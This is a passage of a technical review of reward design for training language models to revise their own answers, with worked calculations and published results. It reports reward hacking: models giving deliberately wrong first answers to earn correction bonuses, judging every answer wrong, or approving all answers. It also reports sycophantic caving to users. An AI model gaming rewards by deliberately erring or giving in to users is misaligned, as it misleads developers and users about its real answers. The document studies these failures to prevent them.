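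c + k > 2 / (1 + α)

With α = 10, a deliberately wrong first answer earns more reward on average than a correct one if the fix rate and break rate add up to more than about 18%. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a fix rate of 9.7% and a break rate of 30.0% on MATH, which add up to 39.7%. A deliberate mistake is also much easier to fix than a real one, because the model has already worked out the right answer.

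SCoRe avoids this problem by not counting the bonus towards the first answer. Kumar and colleagues set the discount factor, the number that multiplies later rewards when training credits them to earlier steps, to zero. They also tried a discount factor of 0.8 with α = 1, and the model still collapsed to making no changes. With those settings, the first answer gets 1.8 in credit if it is right and the model keeps it, and 1.6 if it is wrong and the model fixes it, so keeping a right first answer is still the best outcome. At the same discount factor, an α above 1.25 would have given more credit for fixing a wrong first answer than for keeping a right one.

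Before settling on the masking used in Octopus, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a single reward for the whole response: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.75 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one wrong, and −0.25 for changing a right one to a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began to give deliberately wrong first answers, even when its reasoning was right.

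In one example, the lengths of lines AB and AC were in the ratio 2:5, AC was 25, and the question asked for AB. The model calculated that AB was 10 and matched it to option B, but answered D. After the correction marker, it solved the problem again and answered B, which earned a reward of 1 instead of 0.75. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse overall.

Even a difference of 0.25 can cause this because the training algorithm, GSPO, rescales the rewards for responses to the same question. It subtracts their average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose seven of eight responses keep a right answer and earn 0.75, while the eighth makes a deliberate mistake, fixes it and earns 1. After rescaling, the eighth scores about 2.65 and the others about −0.38 each. Making the difference smaller doesn't remove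 the incentive, since these scores would be exactly the same if the eighth had earned only 0.76.

*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a similar scheme for models that answer questions about images. It gave 0.5 for a right first answer, then added 0.5 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.25 for keeping a right one and nothing for leaving a wrong one, and subtracted 0.25 for breaking a right one. Giving the 0.5 for accuracy to the second answer instead of the first produces the totals that Ding and colleagues used.

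| Outcome | Wan and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right kept | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right broken | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong fixed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong kept | 0 | 0 |

In the original scheme, a model gains nothing by starting with a wrong answer, because keeping a right answer earns more than any fix. But changing a right answer to a wrong one earns 0.25, while leaving a wrong answer wrong earns nothing. If one of eight responses breaks a right answer and the other seven stay wrong, that response scores highest when the other parts of the reward are equal. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the break.

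A single reward for the whole response therefore makes it hard to encourage both a good first answer and a good review. The alternative is to control which rewards apply to the first answer.

### Protecting the first answer

A KL penalty on the first answer can discourage deliberate mistakes, but it doesn't remove the incentive for them. Suppose the original model, after working out that option B is right, would write D only once in 1,000 times. If the trained model always writes D, the divergence rises by about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000). At the weight of 0.1 that SCoRe uses in Stage I for mathematics, the penalty is 0.69. That is more than the 0.25 that a deliberate mistake added to the reward in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, but far less than the 9 it would add with α = 10 if the bonus were credited to the first answer.

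Masking the first answer prevents the reward from directly making its wording more likely. In Octopus's first stage, Ding and colleagues masked the first attempts and added a KL penalty, but used the same reward scheme that had led to deliberate mistakes, with a small addition for correct formatting. The second attempts gradually became more accurate than the first, and they take this as evidence that the model was learning to correct itself.

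In the second stage, the first attempts that Octopus trains on get a reward of 0.75 if both attempts are right and 0 if both are wrong, which favours a right first attempt. A fix gets a higher reward of 1, but Octopus doesn't use that reward to train the wrong first attempt.

*ScRPO* (2025) also credits only the self-correction process. It collects questions that the model got wrong, tells the model that it failed, asks it to reflect and try again, and gives credit if the new answer is right. The model therefore has no reason to make the original mistake. But it knows that every answer it reviews is wrong, so it learns to repair mistakes without having to decide whether an answer is wrong, and it gets no practice in leaving right answers alone.

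In PAG, earlier steps get no credit for later rewards, as with SCoRe's discount factor of zero. PAG also has the model check its first answer before deciding whether to revise it, as the next section explains. When Jiang and colleagues removed the rule on credit, the model began to judge every answer wrong. A verdict of "wrong" always led to another attempt, and the verdict could be rewarded if that attempt succeeded.

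In another test, Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first answer and credited that answer with the reward for the check instead. The model was no longer rewarded for getting its first answer right, and they report that it began to give arbitrary answers, which the check could then correctly mark as wrong. Final accuracy still rose as usual, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the problem.

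A first program with one small error may be much easier to repair than one that takes the wrong approach. But if the first program gets no credit for later rewards and only fully working programs count, both earn 0. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) therefore gives the first program credit for the quality reached after the correction, while the correction gets credit only for the improvement. In this setup, the model can correct its program after running it, so it has outside information.

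This division of credit doesn't reward a deliberate mistake, because a program that works from the start can reach the same final quality as one that needs repair. The version that used it completed its full training run, while the alternatives led to different correction behaviour or failed to train properly.

Scoring corrections by improvement instead of final quality also changed whether a large fraction of the same samples counted as better or worse than average. This can happen when an algorithm compares corrections of different first programs. Subtracting the first score is harmless only when the algorithm compares reviews of the same first answer, as in the calculation for SCoRe's bonus.

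### How unequal weights make a model too conservative

Two differences in reward determine whether revising is worthwhile. Let F be how much higher the reward is for fixing a wrong answer than for leaving it wrong, and B how much higher it is for keeping a right answer than for breaking it. F and B are equal in all three schemes above, at 1 + α in SCoRe, 0.5 in Wan and colleagues' scheme, and 1 in Ding and colleagues' scheme.

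Suppose the model has confidence p that its first answer is right. If it revises, it has a chance c of fixing a wrong answer and a chance k of breaking a right one. The average reward from fixes is (1 − p)cF, and the average loss from breaks is pkB. Revising therefore pays only when

p < Fc / (Fc + Bk)

This threshold is calculated from the definitions and is not a published finding. The calculation assumes that c and k don't vary with confidence, and that the model's confidence is accurate, so answers it holds with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The model doesn't need to calculate the threshold itself, because training will tend to reinforce revision where it raises the reward and discourage it elsewhere.

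When F and B are equal, the threshold is c/(c + k). That is the break-even accuracy again, now applied to one answer instead of a whole test set. With c = 0.4 and k = 0.1, the threshold depends on B as follows:

| Size of B | Revising pays below a confidence of |
|---|---|
| Half of F | 89% |
| Equal to F | 80% |
| Twice F | 67% |
| Three times F | 57% |
| Ten times F | 29% |

If the penalty for breaking a correct answer (B) is three times the reward for fixing a wrong one (F), the model learns to keep its answers when its confidence is between 57% and 80%, although revising them would raise accuracy. If B is half of F, the model also revises answers when its confidence is between 80% and 89%, which lowers accuracy.

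Suppose a model answers 900 questions, 300 each at 50%, 70% and 90% confidence, and gets 630 right at first. If the penalty for breaking a right answer equals the reward for fixing a wrong one, the model revises its answers at 50% and 70%. If the penalty is three times the reward, it revises only those at 50%.

| | B equal to F | B three times F |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 96 | 60 |
| Right answers broken | 36 | 15 |
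| Fix rate | 35.6% | 22.2% |
| Break rate | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| First → second accuracy | 70.0% → 76.7% | 70.0% → 75.0% |

With the larger penalty, the model gets 15 fewer questions right than with the smaller one. A developer could easily mistake the change for an improvement, because the break rate falls by more than half and the review still produces a net gain.

Like a penalty for breaks, a bonus for keeping right answers raises B, because it widens the gap between the rewards for keeping and breaking them. Similarly, developers can raise F with either a bonus for fixing wrong answers or a penalty for leaving them wrong.

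A length penalty also makes the model more conservative if revising takes more text than keeping the answer. With F = B = 1 and the same c and k, a length penalty of 0.1 for each revision lowers the threshold from 80% to 60%. Wan and colleagues avoided this by setting the ideal length of the whole response at twice that of the first solution. This leaves room for a reflection and a second solution, so the model doesn't get a higher reward for skipping them.

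The choice of training problems also matters. If a model can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, it can only learn to revise all of them or none. Suppose it gets 90% of its training problems right, and revising fixes 40% of its wrong answers (c = 0.4) but breaks 10% of its right ones (k = 0.1). Even if fixes and breaks are weighted equally, it gets more reward by never revising. But on harder problems, where it gets only 60% right, revising every answer at the same rates would raise accuracy by 10 points. Adding harder training problems would probably be a better remedy than lowering the penalty B, because a lower B would encourage the model to revise answers that are usually right.

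### Choosing the size of the penalties

If users see only the final answer, breaking a right answer and failing to fix a wrong one both leave them with a wrong answer, so equal weights are the natural choice. A larger penalty B makes sense when breaking an answer does more harm than failing to fix one. For example, a company may already be running a program that works, or a user may have checked the first answer and started to rely on it.

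Suppose a break does three times as much harm as a missed fix. If the model revises 100 answers that it holds with 70% confidence, it will fix 12 and break 7 on average. That is a net gain of five correct answers, but the seven breaks do as much harm as 21 missed fixes, which outweighs the 12 fixes. The model should therefore leave these answers alone. It will score lower on an ordinary accuracy test as a result, but it isn't too conservative for this use.

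*ReCrit* (2026) sets a separate reward for each of four outcomes. A fix earns 1.0, keeping a right answer earns 0.6, leaving a wrong answer wrong earns −0.1, and a break earns −1.0. Keeping a right answer earns less than a fix because the paper treats it as desirable but less informative. The penalty for leaving an answer wrong is small because the model may be unable to solve the problem.

These rewards make F equal to 1.1 and B equal to 1.6. With c = 0.4 and k = 0.1, the threshold is about 73%, so the scheme leans moderately towards keeping answers. The low reward for keeping a right answer makes the scheme less cautious, since raising it to 1.0 would increase B to 2.0 and lower the threshold to 69%. The small penalty for staying wrong makes it more cautious, since raising that penalty from 0.1 to 1.0 would raise the threshold to 83%. A fix also earns more than a kept right answer, so this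 reward could encourage deliberate mistakes if it were also used to train the first answer.

*ReCrit* argues that a symmetric reward can't encourage more correction without also encouraging unnecessary changes. The threshold calculation only partly supports this. When fixes and breaks have equal weight, a change that is more likely to break an answer than fix it already lowers the average reward. Changing the weights makes the model revise more or fewer answers, so the fix rate and the break rate tend to rise or fall together. To raise the fix rate while lowering the break rate, the model has to get better at recognising its mistakes or repairing them.

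*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one model to write hints for another. This isn't self-correction, but the hints can also fix wrong answers or break right ones. The reward is −1 when a hint turns a right answer into a wrong one, but only −0.5 when a wrong answer stays wrong.

The researchers chose a penalty of −0.5 after trying a small range of values on validation data, and nearby values gave a similar rate of harm. Setting both penalties at −1 pushed the model to write more assertive hints on hard questions, where nearly every hint fails, because assertive hints occasionally worked. The assertive style then spread to questions that the other model would have got right without help, and did harm there.

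This agrees with the threshold formula, in which a smaller penalty for staying wrong lowers F and makes the model more cautious. It also shows a limit of the formula, which treats each answer separately even though a habit that a model learns on hard questions can affect its behaviour on easy ones. A low rate of harm doesn't by itself show that −0.5 is the best value, because a more cautious hint writer may also fix fewer mistakes.

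When Wan and colleagues removed the part of the reward that covers fixes and breaks, their 7B model's average score on five tests fell from 53.5% to 52.0%. This was the only part that depended on whether the second answer was right, so the experiment compared rewarding the second answer with not rewarding it at all. It doesn't show whether weights of 0.5 for a fix and −0.25 for a break are good choices.

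The benefit of SRPO also appears to depend on the model or the training set-up. In its developers' tests, SRPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm by 3.7 points. When Ding and colleagues reproduced both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with 16 responses per question, SRPO averaged 68.3% and GRPO 69.1%. The two comparisons also used different tests, but the result is a reason to compare any elaborate reward with a simple one on the model being trained.

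To test a penalty, a developer could train copies of the same model with B equal to F, twice F and three times F, and measure both rates on the same held-out questions. The ratio of B to F matters more than the size of the numbers. Algorithms such as GRPO and GSPO rescale rewards within each group of responses, so multiplying all four rewards by ten doesn't change their contribution to the update. Without this rescaling, larger rewards make the KL penalty relatively weaker, so the developer should keep F the same across runs and change only B.

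## Revising only when the model's own check finds an error

In most of the training methods so far, the model writes a second answer to every question, even if it only repeats the first. A model can instead check its first answer and write a new one only if it judges the first wrong. PAG, the method that Jiang and colleagues compared with SCoRe, works this way. The name stands for Policy as Generative Verifier, because the same model is both the policy, which answers questions, and the verifier, which writes out a check of each answer.

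After its first answer, the model receives a fixed instruction to go through the solution step by step and end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If the verdict is "correct", the first answer stands. If it is "wrong", the model writes a new answer, which is final in most of the experiments. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 129³⁴ + 96³⁸ is divided by 11. Its first answer was wrong because it had given the remainder of 64 divided by 11 as 10. During the check, the model worked through the problem again and got the right remainder, 9.

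During training, each step gets its own reward, based on an answer key. An answer earns 1 if it is right, and a check earns 1 if its verdict is accurate. If the model gets an answer wrong, judges it wrong and then fixes it, the three steps earn 0, 1 and 1. Each reward trains only the step that earned it, and the second answer also gets SCoRe's bonus for improvement.

The training algorithm, PPO, uses these rewards to calculate how much better or worse each step did than expected, and normally rescales those differences across the whole batch. In PAG, a batch mixes answers with verdicts, so the spread of results in one role would affect the size of the updates in the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore rescale the differences separately for each role.

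### What PAG gains over plain two-turn training

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH (%) | Llama3-8B, MATH (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain two-turn | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG's final accuracy was 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than that of plain two-turn training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, nearly all of the difference came from the review. For Llama3-8B, it came from better first answers, and the review added 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 with plain training.

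PAG also produces up to three pieces of text per question, while plain two-turn training produces two. When Jiang and colleagues gave the plain method a third turn, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 64.5%, which cut PAG's lead to 0.7 points. PAG still used less text, because it stops if its check finds the answer correct.

The change rate fell quickly in plain two-turn training but stayed much higher with PAG. It is not entirely clear what this difference means, because the published definition compares first and second answers, and PAG writes no second answer when the check approves the first. If the count excludes approved answers, PAG's change rate covers only questions where the model had already decided to revise, so it would naturally be higher.

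A test of the method's parts gives clearer evidence. When the model had to revise after every check, whatever the verdict, its change rate fell quickly, as in plain two-turn training. Adding a check is therefore not enough to prevent the collapse, and whether the model revises must also depend on the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues also quote a published result for self-rewarding correction, a similar 2025 method that relies more on fine-tuning. This method raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 25.0% to 29.4%. The gain of 4.4 points is larger than PAG's 1.6, but the final accuracy is 7.3 points lower than PAG's. The totals don't show how many answers either method corrected or made wrong.

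### How a check sets the fix and break rates

When a model revises only the answers it flags, each rate is the product of two numbers:

fix rate = share of wrong answers flagged × share of those that revision fixes

break rate = share of right answers flagged × share of those that revision spoils

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 first answers right, and revision corrects 40% of the flagged wrong answers and makes 30% of the flagged right ones wrong. An active check flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A cautious check flags 20% and 2%.

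| | Active check | Cautious check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 180 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Right answers flagged | 70 of 700 | 14 of 700 |
| Answers fixed | 72 | 24 |
| Answers broken | 21 | about 4 |
| Fix rate | 24% | 8% |
| Break rate | 3% | 0.6% |
| First → second accuracy | 70.0% → 75.1% | 70.0% → 72.0% |

If the model revised every answer with the same success rate, it would fix 120 and break 210, and accuracy would fall by 9 points. With either check, accuracy rises instead. The cautious check's break rate is only a fifth of the active check's, but it raises accuracy by 2.0 points rather than 5.1 because it misses 120 more wrong answers.

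The cautious check works better for a more accurate model. When 90% of first answers are correct, the active check would lower accuracy by 0.3 points and the cautious check would raise it by 0.3 points. The two give equal gains when about 87% are correct. In practice, the two checks would probably also differ in how often revision succeeds, since a cautious check is likely to flag the more obvious mistakes.

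After PAG training, Qwen2.5-1.5B flagged 65.8% of its wrong answers on MATH and approved 91.2% of its right ones. Since 62.2% of its first answers were right, it flagged wrong answers on about 24.9% of all questions and right answers on about 5.5%. Checking and revising raised accuracy by 3.0 points. These published figures imply that revision fixed between 12% of the flagged wrong answers, if it spoiled none of the flagged right ones, and 34%, if it spoiled all of them.

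The fix rate was therefore between 8% and 22%, and the break rate was at most 8.8%. The model's check found about two thirds of its mistakes, but its revisions corrected at most about a third of those.

Before training, the same model approved 52.9% of its right answers and flagged only 4.4% of its wrong ones. After SCoRe training, the figures were 14.3% and 0.4%. Many of the SCoRe model's responses probably didn't end with either of the required sentences. Otherwise, the model would have rejected most of its right answers and approved nearly all its wrong ones, which is hard to believe. Some of PAG's apparent improvement in checking may therefore come from learning to state a verdict.

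A developer can also train only the check. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge answers without rewarding it for solving problems, and its own answers still became more accurate, both before and after review. On a separate test of mathematical checking, it scored 78.1 when the training answers came from the current model, close to the full method's 78.5, and 72.0 when they came from a stored set. The distribution shift that affects corrections in fine-tuning therefore seems to affect checks too.

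### When approving every answer earns more

Rewarding accurate verdicts can make a check too conservative. If 90% of first answers are right, a model that approves everything gives an accurate verdict 90% of the time. The active check above would be accurate only 87% of the time, because it wrongly flags 10% of right answers, and most answers are right.

Those false alarms may do little harm. Suppose revision still fixes 40% of flagged wrong answers but now spoils only 10% of flagged right ones. The active check would then raise accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, while approving everything would leave it unchanged. Yet the model that approves everything would earn a higher reward for accurate verdicts.

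The same problem affects individual answers. A model that earns 1 for an accurate verdict should flag an answer only when it is less than 50% confident that it is right. But if revision fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, revising raises accuracy at any confidence below 80%, by the previous section's formula. A model that learned only to give accurate verdicts would therefore approve answers it was 50% to 80% confident in, although revising them would raise accuracy. If revision spoiled right answers at a higher rate than it fixed wrong ones, the same reward would make the model revise too often. This mismatch is inferred from the two thresholds, not observed in an experiment.

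Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn in *S²R* that a model can score well on verdict accuracy by approving everything when most of its answers are right. Their method has a model alternate between answers and checks until a check approves. They compared two kinds of check for the fine-tuning examples. In a "problem-solving" check, the model solves the problem again and compares results. In a "confirmative" check, it examines the answer without re-solving the problem.

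| Model | Kind of check | Right first answers approved (%) | Wrong first answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Problem-solving | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| | Confirmative | 77.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Problem-solving | 90.2 | 67.4 |
| | Confirmative | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Problem-solving | 91.2 | 56.7 |
| | Confirmative | 82.8 | 68.0 |

The problem-solving check was more accurate overall for all three models, but it missed more mistakes. Ma and colleagues suspect that a model solving the problem again is more influenced by its earlier solution. They chose the confirmative check for their later experiments because it was more balanced.

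A more balanced check is not always better, however. If revision fixed 40% of flagged wrong answers and spoiled 30% of flagged right ones, Llama-3.1-8B would gain more from the confirmative check only when its first-answer accuracy was below about 60%. Above that, the check's extra false alarms would spoil more answers than its extra catches would fix. For Qwen2-7B, the confirmative check catches only 2.7 points more of the mistakes but flags 14 points more of the right answers, so it would be the better choice only at a much lower accuracy.

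### Does training push a check towards approval?

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version of PAG that rewarded only the last output, whether that was a verdict or a second answer. This model soon approved every answer, right or wrong, so its final accuracy was the same as its first-answer accuracy.

This reward is equivalent to rewarding final accuracy alone. If the check approves the first answer, the model is rewarded when that answer is right, and if the check flags it, the model is rewarded when the second answer is right. The setup was therefore much like plain two-turn training. First answers kept improving on the training problems, and the model stopped revising. The experiment shows that a check can end up approving every answer, but not that a high share of right answers causes this.

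Rewarding only the final answer doesn't always cause this collapse. In one version of their method, Ma and colleagues gave a response 1 if its last answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, with no reward for the checks, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still became better at flagging its wrong answers. The model had first learned to check and revise from about 3,100 fine-tuning examples, and a KL penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned version. Jiang and colleagues used neither the fine-tuning nor the penalty, and either difference could explain why their model stopped flagging mistakes.

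Ma and colleagues also measured both rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning raised the fix rate and noticeably lowered the break rate, whether they rewarded only the last answer or every answer and verdict. They plotted the rates but did not give the numbers in the text, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge than its direction.

The full version of PAG, which rewards each verdict, also kept the model from defaulting to approval. Qwen2.5-7B got 80.3% of its first answers right on MATH, so approving every answer would have made 80.3% of its verdicts accurate. After training, its verdicts were 90.7% accurate and it flagged 76.4% of its mistakes. The incentive to approve everything would be stronger for a model that gets 95% of its training problems right.

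### Balancing the training data

One remedy is to train the check on more wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues dropped problems that were far too easy or too hard for the model. They did this to make training more efficient and stable, but the filter also removes many problems on which the check would nearly always be right to approve the model's answer.

Their method for rewarding every step separately also compares each verdict only with others that follow the same sequence of successes and failures. When the first answer is wrong, a check that correctly flags it stands out if most other checks approved. This makes rare catches easier to learn from, but it doesn't change how often each kind of answer appears, so the more common kind still has more influence on average.

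Training the check on equal numbers of right and wrong answers could make the model revise too often. If the model normally gets 90% of its answers right, a check trained this way would tend to flag any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. But if revision fixes 40% of flagged wrong answers and spoils 10% of flagged right ones, revising helps on average only when that chance is below 80%. The best mix depends on how well the model revises as well as on how often it is right.

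*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach, in which the threshold for revising can be adjusted. After its first answer, the model outputs a single special token that either ends the response or starts a revision. In the first stage of training, the researchers sample right and wrong answers from the model and teach it to prefer stopping after a right one and revising after a wrong one. In the second stage, they also show it a correct solution after each wrong answer.

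Training in two stages worked better than training on everything at once. With two stages, Llama-3.2-1B scored 28.1% on GSM8K instead of 22.6%, and its check had an AUROC of 76% instead of 71%. AUROC is the chance that the check gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher approval score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A check that gave every answer the same score would get 50%, however many of the answers were right.

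AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, but not how many of each the model flags. Those numbers depend on the threshold, which Lee and colleagues set at the point where stopping and revising are equally likely. Because the model gives a probability for each choice, a developer could move the threshold without further training. Testing several thresholds on held-out questions and keeping the one with the highest final accuracy would be an easy way to correct a check that approves too many answers.

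Lee and colleagues also compared the revisions with fresh attempts that the model made whenever its check triggered a revision. The revisions were more accurate, which is some evidence that the model was correcting its first attempt and not just benefiting from a second try.

### Right answers that the check keeps rejecting

Without training, a model's own check can do more harm than good, especially over several rounds. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time, then judged the answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first bad step, went back to the step before and continued from there. It repeated this until it judged the answer correct, found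 no bad step or ran out of rounds.

The researchers compared a single check with three rules based on nine checks:

| Model revises if | Wrong answers flagged (%) | Right answers flagged (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check objects | 68.3 | 33.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 36 |
| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6 | 69.1 | 8.1 | 21.4 | 27 |
| Most of nine checks object | 70.2 | 30.1 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 33 |
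| All nine checks object | 34.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 37 |

The break-even figures are calculated from the published rates. Requiring all nine checks to agree nearly halved the break rate compared with a single check, but it cut the fix rate by almost as much, so the break-even accuracy barely changed. A model that got more than about 37% of its first answers right would lose accuracy under any of the four rules. The stricter rule made the models less likely to change an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

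Samanta and colleagues also grouped the results by the round in which the model finally accepted its answer. In later rounds, the model flagged a larger share of wrong answers but became much worse at recognising right ones. They conclude that the model keeps revising right answers until a revision makes them wrong.

Part of this decline probably comes from which answers reach each round. Suppose a check always approves 90 of 100 right answers and always rejects the other 10. It approves 90% in the first round, but the only unchanged right answers left for the second round are the 10 it rejects, so it approves none of them, even though the check itself hasn't changed. Whatever the cause of the decline, every extra round gives the model another chance to spoil a right answer that it can't recognise.

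Models trained to check themselves seem to have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues trained three models with the confirmative check, and the verdicts of all three were less accurate overall than on either right or wrong first answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 65.7% overall, but 77.3% on right first answers and 78.2% on wrong ones. If the overall figure covers every round, checks after the first round must have been much less accurate. Later checks also deal with harder cases, because easy questions tend to leave the loop early.

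Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with PAG kept getting slightly more accurate when Jiang and colleagues allowed it up to eight attempts. Training with four attempts instead of two raised its accuracy at the eighth attempt by 1.0 point. A trained check can therefore be good enough that later rounds don't lower overall accuracy, although a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model recognises right answers as well as before.

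### Going back to the first answer

Samanta and colleagues reduced the damage with a simple rule based on how the loop ended:

| How the loop ended | Right first answers broken (%) | Wrong first answers fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The check approved the answer | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| The check objected, but the model found no bad step | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| The model ran out of rounds | 77.4 | 5.4 |

In the last two cases, they discarded the revisions and restored the first answer. This loses a few fixes but prevents a large share of the revisions that would have made a correct answer wrong. With this rule, the method produced a net gain in nearly every round and did better than two other prompting methods on every model except the smallest Llama. Unlike a stricter check, the rule makes the model more reluctant to change an answer only in cases where its revisions have done poorly.

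Another way to limit the damage from bad revisions is to revise many attempts and take a vote. *Refining Over Resampling* describes a method that revises every solution without first checking whether it needs revision. The model writes eight solutions, critiques and corrects each one four times, and then takes the most common final answer. Individual corrections often changed right answers to wrong ones, but the vote removed many of those errors. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% on MATH, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions.

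The comparison favors revision, because the method writes 104 pieces of text per problem instead of 8 (eight solutions, plus three pieces for each in every round). The critiques did help, since accuracy fell to 55.6% when the model made corrections without them. A critique doesn't end the process, but it may confirm that a solution is right, which can make the model more likely to keep its answer.

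A model can also check its reasoning steps while it is still writing an answer, before there is a correct answer that a revision could make wrong. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) trains a small gate, built on the model's own network, that accepts or rejects each proposed step. Part of the training compares alternative next steps for the same unfinished solution, so the gate can't do well on that part by approving everything. Across three reasoning models and five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose by 5.4 to 10.1 points over a single pass, and the models generated 21% to 40% more text. The model that writes the steps stays frozen during training, so the gain must come from rejecting steps and trying again, not from better first drafts.

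## Training a model to hold its answer when a user objects

Users often object to an answer without giving a reason, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A model caves when it responds by giving up a correct answer. Researchers treat caving as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong. Developers train models not to cave, but this training can make a model too reluctant to change its answers, as can fine-tuning on too many examples in which the model keeps its answer.

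Suppose a developer writes 1,000 training conversations in which the model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model stands by its answer. Standing by its answer is right every time, so the model can do well by ignoring objections. Because the users object only to right answers, the model could also wrongly learn to treat an objection as a sign that it was right.

Tests that challenge only right answers have the same gap. An evaluator also has to challenge wrong answers to find out whether training has made a model stubborn.

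### Reply length and the two rates

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both outcomes for four open models: OLMo-2 7B and three sizes of Qwen3, up to 8 billion parameters. The four-option questions came from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lee read the first answer directly from the probabilities the model gave the four letters. The user then objected with the two sentences quoted above, and the model wrote a reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Lee then read the final answer the same way as the first.

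| Model and dataset | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 12.3 | 8.4 | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 13.6 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 21.8 | 13.0 | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 70.5 | 43.1 | 12.6 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 21.3 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 85.9 | 49.6 | 3.6 | +3.9 |
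| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 27.3 | 16.9 | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 59.0 | 33.7 | 19.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 36.8 | 12.8 | −1.2 |

With room for a full reply after the user objected, Qwen3-4B fixed 43.2% of its wrong MMLU answers, up from 12.3% with shorter replies. Its break rate, the share of right answers it abandoned, also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Overall, the objection raised accuracy by 5.7 points with full replies, compared with a 1.3-point drop with shorter ones. A sycophancy test that counted only abandoned right answers would have scored the model as worse with longer replies.

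The gains with long replies are statistically clear in all three Qwen comparisons, but only Qwen3-8B has a statistically clear loss with short replies. For OLMo-2, which answered 500 questions per run, none of the changes in accuracy is distinguishable from zero. Its small loss on ARC still fits the break-even rule, because its two rates give a break-even accuracy of 74.2% and it started above that, at 76.6%.

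A 256-token limit cut off 83% of Qwen3-4B's replies before the model had finished reasoning, while a 1,024-token limit cut off 6%. Under the longer limit, the model gave up 38.7% of its right answers when its reply was cut off and 12.4% when it finished. Harder questions may lead to longer replies, which would explain some of that difference.

Part of the improvement probably comes from ordinary reasoning. The model had to give its first answer without any reasoning, so its reply to the objection was its first chance to work through the question. The study did not include a comparison that gave the model the same space to reason without an objection. The gains may therefore partly reflect weak first answers, a problem Kamoi and colleagues found in earlier work on self-correction. A model that reasons before its first answer would have less room to improve.

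How researchers extract the final answer can also change which models look sycophantic. When Lee made OLMo-2 answer immediately after the objection, without writing a reply first, it never changed an answer. When it wrote full replies, it abandoned 19.7% of its correct MMLU answers, but it began about 80% of those replies by conceding with a phrase such as "You're right". Grading by the opening words would have greatly overestimated how often it gave in.

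Uncertainty only partly explains why the models gave up right answers. They were more likely to give up those in which they had low confidence, but even with full replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

### Turning caving down turns fixing down

Lee also tried to reduce caving with activation steering. The study recorded Qwen3-4B's internal state just after the objection, then compared the average state when the model went on to keep a right answer with the average when it caved. Adding the difference between the two averages at one layer pushed the model towards keeping its answer.

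At one strength, steering cut caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the fix rate from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. The model had almost stopped changing its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Lee then removed the part of the signal that also affected wrong answers, but the two rates still rose and fell together. Steering had even less effect on the other models. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at most, and on OLMo-2 it did no better than a random signal of the same size.

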